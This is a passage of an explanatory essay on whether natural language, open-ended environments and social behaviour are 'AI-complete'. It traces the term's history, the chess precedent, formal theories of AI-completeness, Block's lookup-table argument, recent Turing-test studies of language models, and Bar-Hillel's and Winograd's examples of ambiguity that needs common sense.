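# Whether language, open-ended environments and social behaviour require general intelligence

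## What the claim says

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a task "AI-complete" if they believe a machine would need general intelligence to do it as well as people do. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones, at about the level of a competent person, though how to measure it is disputed. Narrow competence is skill at one task or family of tasks that does not carry over to others, such as a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic. The tasks most often called AI-complete are using natural language (the languages people speak, not programming languages), acting in open-ended environments (where nobody can list in advance the situations that will arise), and behaving in ways that people accept.

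For most of the field's history the claim was hard to test, because no machine came close to doing any of these things. That changed with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developers train on a vast body of text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Training adjusts the values to raise the probability of the one that came next in the text. To produce writing, the software picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, using worked examples and rewards for good answers. Nobody writes rules of grammar into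 the model, and the same model translates, writes computer programs and answers exam questions.

### Where the term comes from

The term dates from the 1980s, when the typical commercial AI product was the expert system, a program that applied hand-written rules to one specialised subject. Mallery (1994), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper he first presented in 1988, put the number of rules at between 300 and 15,000. These programs worked only on subjects that had clear boundaries and changed little. When a case fell outside what the programmers had foreseen, the programs failed suddenly and could not recover, a fault that engineers called brittleness. Doctors never left a medical expert system to handle a patient unsupervised. The difficulty of a task for people was also turning out to be a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. Mallery noted that fairly simple programs could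 reproduce much of what an expert knows, while common sense remained "practically inscrutable".

People usually credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with the term "AI-complete". The attribution is plausible but thinly documented. Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* repeats it on Wikipedia's authority, and *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, gives neither a year nor an occasion. It is clearer that the term is modelled on "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. NP-complete problems are hard problems so closely linked that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. The term "AI-complete" therefore suggests that the problems of AI are linked in the same way. Erik Mueller used it in that sense in his 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, where he wrote that daydreaming was one more AI-complete problem and that whoever solved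 one such problem could solve them all. Mueller's remark rested only on the analogy, whereas there are proofs for NP-completeness, and formal definitions of "AI-complete" came later.

The term *AI-complete* reached a wider public in 1991 through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry defines a problem as AI-complete if its solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", which it explains as making a human-level intelligence. (Some academic writers, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, keep "strong AI" for machines with conscious experience, but the glossary uses it only for ability.) The examples are seeing and using a natural language as well as a human does. Both may look like separate modules, according to the entry, but all attempts "so far (1991)" had foundered on the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need. The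 2003 edition has nearly the same text with the year changed. By this definition, solving one problem depends on solving another, but the evidence given is a run of failures. That shows only that a problem is hard, and it could be hard for reasons unrelated to general intelligence.

Stuart Shapiro gave fuller reasons in his 1992 entry for the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*. In a later revision of that entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, he calls an area of research AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. Yampolskiy quotes the 1992 text on language, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. The revision gives the same reasons for these four areas and also lists learning and robotics.

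Shapiro argues that people have put virtually all human knowledge into words, or could, and that research had shown that understanding a language takes encyclopedic knowledge. Shapiro therefore concludes that a complete language system "will also be a complete intelligent system". These premises imply that a competent user of language must know a great deal, but the conclusion also requires the assumption that whatever holds the knowledge can use it to make a plan, learn a trade or find its way round a strange kitchen. Much of the present dispute over language models is about that assumption.

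Shapiro's case for problem solving is that every area of AI consists of problems to solve. This is true, but only because problem solving in that sense covers the whole field. His case for vision also relies on a broad definition. He writes that interpreting an image may need general intelligence if we take "interpreting" broadly enough. A program that could pick out the bride's mother in a wedding photograph would have to know something about families, while one that only found the faces would not. Choosing which of these counts as "solving vision" therefore decides whether vision requires general intelligence, before anyone builds a program.

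Learning is a different case, because the ultimate learning machine would not have to be generally intelligent at the outset. Its makers could send it to school, where it would become so. The entry on robotics comes closest to the modern argument about open-ended environments, because a robot in the physical world must solve problems and learn in order to cope with new circumstances. Social behaviour is on neither list. The closest early candidate is foreign policy, which Yampolskiy includes among probable AI-complete problems based on Mallery's paper.

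### What "requires" can mean

All these statements depend on the word "requires", or a similar term such as "presupposes" or "is equivalent to", and "requires" can mean at least three different things.

On a logical reading, the claim is that doing the task entails being able to do everything else a competent person can do. One conceivable machine that did the task but lacked one of those other abilities would refute the claim, even if nobody could ever build the machine.

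A weaker, practical reading is that the only feasible way to build a machine that does the task is to build a general one. Narrow solutions may exist in principle, but they would take too many rules, too much memory or centuries of work. Refuting this reading requires a working narrow machine, not just a thought experiment.

On an evidential reading, doing the task is good evidence of generality. This reading allows exceptions, and the strength of the evidence depends on what else we know about whatever did the task. A person who plays strong chess can almost certainly also hold a conversation and boil an egg, because people generally can. We can't safely infer the same range of abilities in a machine that plays strong chess.

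The logical reading implies the practical one, which in turn implies the evidential one, but the reverse implications don't hold. An objection that refutes the logical claim may therefore not refute the other two, and showing that a task is good evidence of generality does not show that generality is the only way to do it. Writers on the subject easily shift between the readings. Mueller's formula and Shapiro's "equivalent" are both logical in form, though Shapiro's appeal to encyclopedic knowledge concerns what a builder would have to put in. The Jargon File uses a word from logic, but its evidence could support the practical claim at most.

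The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known statement of the claim for language in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reports a common opinion that full human-level understanding of language is AI-complete, meaning that the problem is about as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence. On this account, someone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult does would most probably find that it could already do everything else human intelligence can do, or that very little work remained. This is the practical reading of the claim, because Bostrom compares two engineering projects and says only that success in one would probably mean success or near-success in the other. He would not need "probably" if one entailed the other. Because he allows for a little remaining work, the language machine can also come first, as long as the general machine follows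 soon. He doesn't say how soon, but a machine that mastered language and still couldn't do the rest many years later would count against him.

### The chess precedent

Chess was once thought to require general intelligence, as language later was. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the early chess programs. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The three men wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

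Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls thinking this far-fetched even at the time. Hofstadter's prediction is the practical reading in its purest form, and it had the merit of being testable.

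In May 1997 IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It chose its moves by search. From the current position it generated the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. Searching every possible game to the end would give perfect play, but there are far too many games, so the machine stopped at some depth and scored each position there by estimating which side stood better. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose the move best for itself, and played the move that led to the best score it could guarantee. Special-purpose chips let it examine more than a hundred million positions a second, and chess masters helped IBM's engineers tune the scoring and prepare the openings.

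This procedure deals only with chess. Davis, writing after Kasparov had won an earlier match against the machine in 1996, remarked that it had astonishingly little knowledge even of chess. It could not answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, or explain what checkmate is. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by working out where the program was weak and steering the game there, and the program had no such power of abstraction. Kasparov lost to the machine a year later despite this ability. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable. He may well be right, but his argument defends abstraction in general, while Hofstadter's prediction was about chess.

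The method did not transfer because it depends on features that chess has and most of life lacks. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, pointed to the limited branching of the tree of moves. A typical position offers a few dozen legal moves, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes who has won. Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical when there are more branches or the chain of steps is longer. Bostrom gives an example in *Past Developments and Present Capabilities*, the first chapter of his book. In a system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can find a five-line proof by checking all 3,125 combinations. Finding a fifty-line proof this way would mean checking 5⁵⁰ combinations, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴. A remark in conversation has no list of legal replies to search, and no final score to rank them by.

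Yampolskiy offers a reason more specific to AI-completeness. One can put problems from other fields as questions in a conversation, but one cannot restate them as chess problems, because the starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information. If that is correct, chess was a bad candidate from the start, and computers' success at it is weaker evidence about language than a sceptic might like. However, Yampolskiy gave this explanation fifteen years after the match, and leaders of the field had taken chess for the core of the intellect. The episode does discredit the inference that a machine would need general intelligence for a task because people use theirs for it.

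### When a machine does the task

When a machine appears to do a task that people once called AI-complete, there are three possible explanations. The machine may be generally intelligent, the task may never have needed general intelligence, or the test may have covered only a smaller or easier version of the task.

Deep Blue showed that championship chess does not need general intelligence, because it could play a complete championship game and do nothing else. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter later grants that the machine plays very good chess but says this doesn't matter if it reveals nothing about how people play. Shapiro describes such changes of mind as habitual. People stop regarding a task as AI as soon as programmers conquer it, so the field keeps only its failures. James Slagle's program SAINT counted as AI research when it solved integration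 problems at the level of first-year calculus students, but many people saw no AI in later commercial software that did far more. If observers conclude that a task was easy merely because a machine has done it, no success could ever be evidence of generality. The conclusion that a task does not need generality therefore requires independent support, such as a system that does the whole task and demonstrably fails at others.

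Critics have also long replied that a machine succeeded at only part of a task. Bostrom recounts in *Past Developments and Present Capabilities* that when sceptics said no machine could do a particular thing, early AI researchers liked to build a program that did it in a "microworld", a small, well-defined artificial domain. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, followed typed English instructions and answered questions in English, but only about a simulated world of blocks. After IBM's Watson beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Yampolskiy argued that answering questions was AI-complete only if a question could draw on earlier ones, and that machines could already handle isolated questions. Critics can abuse this verdict too, because there is always something more a person could have done. It is fair when the critic can name the missing part,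 and more convincing if the critic named it before the test.

Concluding that the machine is general requires results on many other tasks, preferably ones its makers did not have in mind. Even if the machine is general, the task may not have needed generality, because general machines can also do things that narrow ones can, just as a person can add up a bill that a calculator could have added. A general system's success therefore leaves the practical reading undecided until somebody has made a serious attempt with a narrow system.

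## Conversation as a test that contains every other problem

Conversation looks like a better candidate for an AI-complete task than chess, because people can talk about anything. An interrogator can ask for a recipe, a proof or advice on a family quarrel, and follow up on the answers. The idea that only general reason could handle such questioning is much older than computers.

### Descartes and Turing

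In the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed conversation as a way to tell a machine in human shape from a real person. He could imagine a machine that uttered words, and even one that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out when you touched it in another, but not one that put words together in new ways to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. His second test was to watch what the machine does. It might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from understanding.

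Descartes argued that a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action, whereas reason is a universal instrument that serves on every occasion. He called it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough arrangements for all the events of life, which in his time meant impossible for all practical purposes. He was therefore claiming that a machine with a vast number of special parts was conceivable but that nobody could make it.

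The English mathematician Alan Turing undercut the premise about separate parts. In 1936 he described a universal machine, a single device that can carry out any procedure written as instructions. Modern computers are machines of this kind, so they can do something new with a new program and no new parts. Gonçalves (*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025) argues that Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* was above all a demonstration of what this universality makes possible. It was still unknown whether anyone could find the right program for conversation.

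Turing's 1950 paper introduced the imitation game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, then says which is which. Typing hides voice and appearance, and Turing thought the questions could cover almost any field of human activity. He predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

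According to Gonçalves, Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess as rule-bound and demanded mastery of human language instead. The test therefore sets a standard that sceptics chose before any machine could meet it. Turing also made it a condition that the machine learn its part, and in a 1951 broadcast he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange its lessons so that they produced a structure somebody had planned in advance. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) points out that he offered a pass only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

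### Formal theories of AI-completeness

Neither Descartes nor Turing proved that conversation contains every other problem. Between 2003 and 2012, several computer scientists tried to make the idea precise, using the theory of NP-completeness as their model.

Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined a hard AI problem in a 2003 paper on CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as a row of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. They needed the definition because a CAPTCHA works only while people can solve it and programs can't. In Yampolskiy's account of the definition, an AI problem has three parts: a set S of instances, a probability distribution D over those instances, and a function f that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer an instance drawn from D correctly with a probability above a threshold δ. A program solves the problem if it answers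 correctly with a probability of at least δ and never takes longer than a time limit τ. The problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that one is hard to find.

Yampolskiy remarks that this makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus among researchers. The definition suits a website owner, who only needs a puzzle that programs can't solve for the next few years, but it doesn't require that a hard problem need general intelligence. A problem stops being hard in this sense once somebody writes a program that solves it well enough, even if that program can do nothing else.

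In *Towards a Theory of AI Completeness* (2007), Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir proposed a human-assisted Turing machine, a computer that can put questions to a person as it works. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.) The person serves as an oracle, a component that returns answers by a method the model doesn't specify. In the simplest version, the oracle answers certain kinds of yes-or-no question correctly and at once. In three more realistic versions, it takes time to answer, is right only with some probability, or does better for pay. Commercial services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people earn small sums for tasks that programs can't do, already worked in roughly this way.

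The model lets a theorist classify a problem by how the work is divided between person and machine, so it can account for partial progress. If a new program halves the number of questions a person has to answer for a translation system, the problem has become easier, even though nobody has solved it. However, a smaller human share doesn't show whether the remaining work needs general intelligence or just one more special skill.

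Yampolskiy's 2012 theory defines "AI-complete" in the style of NP-completeness. He starts from a human oracle, a function that takes in one string of text and returns another. The version he calls HumanBest can compute anything that any human mind can compute. An AI problem is any problem that this oracle can solve. The definitions also use polynomial time, the usual standard for efficient computation. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

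A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a program can convert every other AI problem into it in polynomial time. Such a conversion is called a reduction, and it lets anyone who can solve the AI-complete problem solve the others with little extra computation. A problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it. A problem is AI-easy if an ordinary program could solve it in polynomial time with an oracle for some AI problem.

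### The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete

Yampolskiy's proof has two steps, one for each condition. First, the human oracle can pass the Turing test. He says this follows trivially, since the test requires human-level performance and the oracle has it by definition. Second, every AI problem reduces to the Turing test. Each problem is an input string whose solution is an output string, so the interrogator can ask the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. This conversion takes hardly any computation, so the Turing test is AI-complete.

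The river-crossing puzzle shows how the second step works. A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves them unattended, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. A planning program would store this as a list of objects, a starting position, a goal and two forbidden pairs. To reduce the puzzle to a Turing test, a simple program uses templates to turn each entry into a sentence. It then adds a request to reply only in letters, one for each crossing, with W, G or C for what the farmer takes and N for nothing. A correct reply is GNWGCNG, which means that the farmer takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage, returns alone and fetches the goat. A second simple program can turn the letters back into moves and check that no forbidden pair is left unattended.

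The conversion takes little computation because the question's length grows only in proportion to the length of the puzzle's description. Neither program does any planning, so whoever answers the question must do all of it. Anyone who could answer all such questions as well as people do could therefore also solve all such puzzles as well as people do.

Yampolskiy uses further reductions to extend the class. He shows that an oracle for answering questions could pass the Turing test if questions may refer back to earlier ones, and that an oracle for understanding speech could answer written questions if text-to-speech software read them aloud first. He classes programming as AI-hard because anyone who could write any program to order could pass a Turing test by writing, for each remark, a program that replies as an average person would. But some programming tasks may be beyond people, so programming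 may not be an AI problem in his sense.

A simple count supports Yampolskiy's point that a chess position holds too little information to meet the condition. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, which gives at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁷¹. Specifying one takes fewer than 240 bits, about as much as thirty characters of ordinary computer text, which is too short to state the river puzzle.

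The proof is valid given its definitions, but it is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from them. It would apply equally to any channel that carried arbitrary text in both directions. How its two idealisations relate to an actual test is a harder question.

One of them is the oracle. The reduction needs HumanBest to give the right answer whenever anyone alive could, whether the task is translating Finnish, proving theorems in algebraic geometry or diagnosing rare eye diseases. No individual can do all of this. Passing an actual Turing test requires answering as one person would, and one person often doesn't know the answer. The two requirements can conflict. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) recalls a contest in which a judge mistook a human participant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A machine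 that matched HumanBest would be identified as a machine within minutes. Yampolskiy also describes a second oracle, HumanAverage, which returns the average decision of all human minds. If the proof used HumanAverage instead, it would establish the problem-solving ability of a typical person, which is closer to what people usually mean by general intelligence.

The other idealisation is that the proof covers every possible question, whereas an interrogator asks only a few. Yampolskiy's reason for excluding chess applies here too. A conversation with a time limit and short messages can hold only a limited amount of information, so a five-minute Turing test isn't AI-complete by his definition either. Only a conversation of unlimited length would be.

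### A machine made of stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block showed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that limiting the length of the conversation would let a machine pass the test just by looking up its replies. Suppose people write out in advance every sensible conversation of some fixed length. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly those words and sends the next line from it. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way. Its replies are as sensible as those of the people who wrote the conversations. Block concluded that behaving intelligently isn't enough for being intelligent, because it also matters how a machine produces its behaviour.

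Even for a conversation of 100 words, which takes less than a minute to read aloud, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words, or 10⁴, allows (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of that length, while the universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, and the machine needs only the sensible ones. According to Legg and Hutter, people can guess the next letter of English text so well that each character carries only about one bit of new information. A hundred words come to some 600 characters, so there are about 2⁶⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, plausible passages of that length. The machine also needs only one good reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge writes half of the text, the number falls to about 2³⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is still billions of times the number of atoms.

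The size of the table doesn't make the claim logically true, because Block's machine is at least conceivable. It would answer the river puzzle because somebody wrote the answer into the table, but it couldn't learn anything, handle a hundred-and-first word, or boil an egg by following its own instructions.

In practice, no one could build a lookup table with 10⁹⁰ entries, so a machine that talks sensibly about anything has to work out most of its replies from something far smaller. Legg and Hutter report David Dowe's proposal that the test also require a compressed representation of the subject matter. This would rule out the table, but a compact system could still be either a general reasoner or a large collection of regularities about language that fails outside conversation. The size of the table also depends on the assumption that judges might say anything. If most people open with a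 greeting and a question about the weather, a far smaller stock of replies will cover much of what they say.

Chutchev (2010), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, proves a similar result about predictable judges. His model treats the judge and the human partner as two fixed programs. For any such pair, some machine passes the test while ignoring every question. The machine runs the whole test in advance with the partner's program on both sides, records the answers, and replays them during the real test. Since the judge gets the same answers from both parties, it asks the same questions as in the advance run and never finds a difference.

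Chutchev also proves that no general method can construct such a machine for every judge and partner, and that one particular pair of judge and partner would eventually catch every machine whose answering time has an upper limit. People aren't fixed programs, so these theorems don't apply directly to live tests. But they do show why a pass means more if the machine's makers couldn't foresee the questions, which is an advantage of live interrogators over a published exam.

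### Language models take the test

For decades the machines that entered Turing tests were much closer to Block's table than to a general reasoner. The best known is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It looks for keywords in what the user types and uses hand-written rules to turn them into a reply, often a question. The Loebner Prize competition, held annually from 1991 to 2019, attracted chatbots that relied largely on scripted answers, according to *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025). Sugawara and Tsugita mention a winner that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human speed.

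Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the longest series of tests on language models. They began with a two-party version, in which the judge talks to one party and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a public online test in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, and took real people for human in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, in which the figures were 54% for GPT-4, 67% for people and 22% for ELIZA. In this design a suspicious judge can call everyone a machine, so real people fail a third of the time, and it is hard to tell what score a machine ought to reach.

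Turing's three-party version avoids this, because each judge has to choose between a machine and a person. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that models had passed it, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people do studies for pay. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to question both parties, in messages of at most 300 characters. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

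Jones and Bergen gave some of the models only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, the rules of the game, and some recent news. Others also got a persona, which told them to write like a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. At 50%, judges do no better than chance.

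| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta), with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed, and judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person in the other window. Judges spotted ELIZA most of the time, so they could tell a machine from a person when the difference was obvious. This matters because a score of 50% could also come from judges who weren't trying. Turing's forecast required the machine to mislead the interrogator only three times in ten, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard overall even without the persona.

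The most informative result is that the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, though the model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without it. The extra instructions concerned manner, which therefore accounted for about half of the score. Critics may object that Turing ruled out this sort of coaching, although Gonçalves, who stresses the rule, accepts that language models now pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. They concede that the models couldn't easily work out for themselves what behaviour looks human.

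### Longer and stricter tests

One objection to a five-minute test is that a longer conversation would expose the machine. Rahimov and colleagues cite two studies with longer conversations. In Temtsin and colleagues (2025), which set no time limit, judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. In Restrepo Echavarría (2025), judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten conversations of about seven minutes. Both studies used older models than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not be why the judges did better.

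Jones and Bergen tested the objection by repeating the experiment with 205 new participants, who had to talk for a full fifteen minutes and exchanged a median of 22 messages in each conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The number of messages made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This answers the objection for fifteen-minute conversations, but not for much longer ones. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests of an hour or more might be more exacting.

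Rahimov and colleagues think the judges' motivation matters more. They object that Jones and Bergen neither checked that participants understood the task nor rewarded them for a right answer, and that people who play both judge and witness may confuse the two roles. In their stricter version, each participant had one role and passed a short quiz on the instructions. The judge and the human witness worked together to expose the machine, and both earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. An off-the-shelf language model passed a simple two-minute test with one chat window but failed this five-minute test. The two tests differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. But the stricter one is closer to Turing's game, in which the human witness tries to help the interrogator.

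Jones and Bergen's tests were also all in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran one in Finland, where they expected the machine to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. To avoid coaching ChatGPT 5.2, they had it write its own instructions from the description of the experiment that participants received, instead of writing a persona for it. They added only a limit on the length of its replies. Thirty-six judges sent written questions to a machine and a person and compared the answers. Sessions lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each on average.

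At the end, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the result doesn't differ significantly from chance. But with so few judges, it is also compatible with a true success rate for judges of about two in three. The result still weakens the complaint about coaching, because the model developed a convincing manner without being given one.

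A smaller experiment in March 2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone judged everyone else, and the people still sometimes took models for human. A test with expert judges is missing. Jones and Bergen found that participants who knew more about language models or used chatbots often were no more accurate, but these were ordinary people reporting their own knowledge and habits in a survey. Jones and Bergen suggest future experiments with trained judges, specialists in AI or psychology, and cash incentives.

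### What a pass is evidence of

In the proof of AI-completeness, the interrogator uses the conversation to pose problems. Judges in experiments rarely do this. Jones and Bergen classified their judges' strategies in the five-minute tests and found small talk in 61% of games and questions about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in 50%. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reason for a verdict was the witness's style of writing. A pass under these conditions shows that the models can chat convincingly with strangers, but it is weak evidence that they can do everything a judge could ask about, since so few judges tested their knowledge or reasoning.

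Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct measure of intelligence. They still resist the view that the models won by tricks. They argue that a machine has to beat a real person in every round, which takes more than appearing plausibly human, so it might fail for superficial reasons but could not succeed by tricks alone. The Finnish results suggest that mimicry can achieve more than they allow. Judges who relied on language, mostly on whether an answer used colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right. If judges share a mistaken idea of what marks someone as human, a machine that fits the idea can beat real people who don't.

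Rahimov and colleagues take scores above 50% as a sign of a faulty experiment, since a machine can't be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that some people would also match that idea better than others. This seems right, and it explains the scores. It also means that a score above 50% measures the judges' expectations as much as the machine's ability.

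Gonçalves objects to explanations of this kind in general. He asks who, before language models, would have said that learning and using a language takes no intelligence. He suspects that critics are following the familiar habit of downgrading a task once a machine has done it. In this case, though, critics can name what the machine was mostly not asked to do, because Turing's example questions included chess, arithmetic and poetry, and most judges never tried anything similar.

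More demanding questions wouldn't necessarily repair the test, because a machine can now fail by answering too well. Among the reasons Jones and Bergen's judges gave for their verdicts, one of the most reliable was that the human witness didn't know something. A model that can do university mathematics therefore has to hide that ability to pass. Sugawara and Tsugita's account of older criticisms also implies that the test makes machines conceal whatever abilities people lack. Sugawara and Tsugita propose treating any test of language understanding as inductive evidence and specifying in advance which ability it is meant to measure. For the claim that conversation contains every other problem, that ability is solving the problems, which one can test by setting them and marking the answers, without asking the machine to imitate a person.

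## Why translation and pronouns seemed to need common sense

For decades, many researchers thought that translating a sentence or working out what a pronoun refers to required common sense, the everyday knowledge that nearly all adults share, even though these are much smaller tasks than holding a conversation. They argued that a reader may need any fact about the world to understand the next sentence, so a machine that could understand every sentence would need to know all the facts.

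### Bar-Hillel's box

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a machine that translated Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the machine had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, thought this was unrealistic.

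Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gives a short passage in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." In English, a pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity, but a translator has to resolve it because another language is very unlikely to have one word for both. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make a computer choose correctly, except by some trick for this sentence that would fail on others.

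A toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, so it fits only inside the playpen. Dictionaries and grammars of the time didn't contain such facts about size. Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, had suggested in 1949 that a program could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. He imagined a program that translates "pen" into French by association with nearby words. It would correctly choose *plume*, the writing tool, in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would also choose *plume* in "The inkstand was in the pen", where that is wrong. The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words occur together can't tell them apart.

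Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing facts. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and fewer than ten. People infer these facts as needed rather than storing them all. A machine would have to make the same inferences in the same circumstances, and nobody had a serious proposal for how to make it do so. His objection therefore concerned general reasoning as well as the size of the machine's dictionary.

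Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, he argued, a machine could match a qualified translator only with a human editor to correct it. He also warned against measuring progress by the number of ambiguities a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that cuts them to about eighty seems almost finished, even though four words could still have three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81). He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to remain out of reach.

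Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) forecast that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even on scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), another researcher in the field, accepted the main outlines of his critique. Bar-Hillel was making what the first section calls a practical claim. He argued that building a translating machine would first require solving a far harder problem, not that such a machine would be able to do everything else a person can.

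### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Terry Winograd, who wrote the blocks program SHRDLU, gave a similar example for pronouns in his 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers need other knowledge to tell who "they" are. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) spell out that knowledge in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A council that fears a demonstration will turn violent has a reason to refuse the permit, but the demonstrators' own fear of violence would rarely give it one. The council also has a reason to refuse if the demonstrators advocate violence, but not if it advocates violence itself. Readers also have expectations about how councils and demonstrators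 usually behave.

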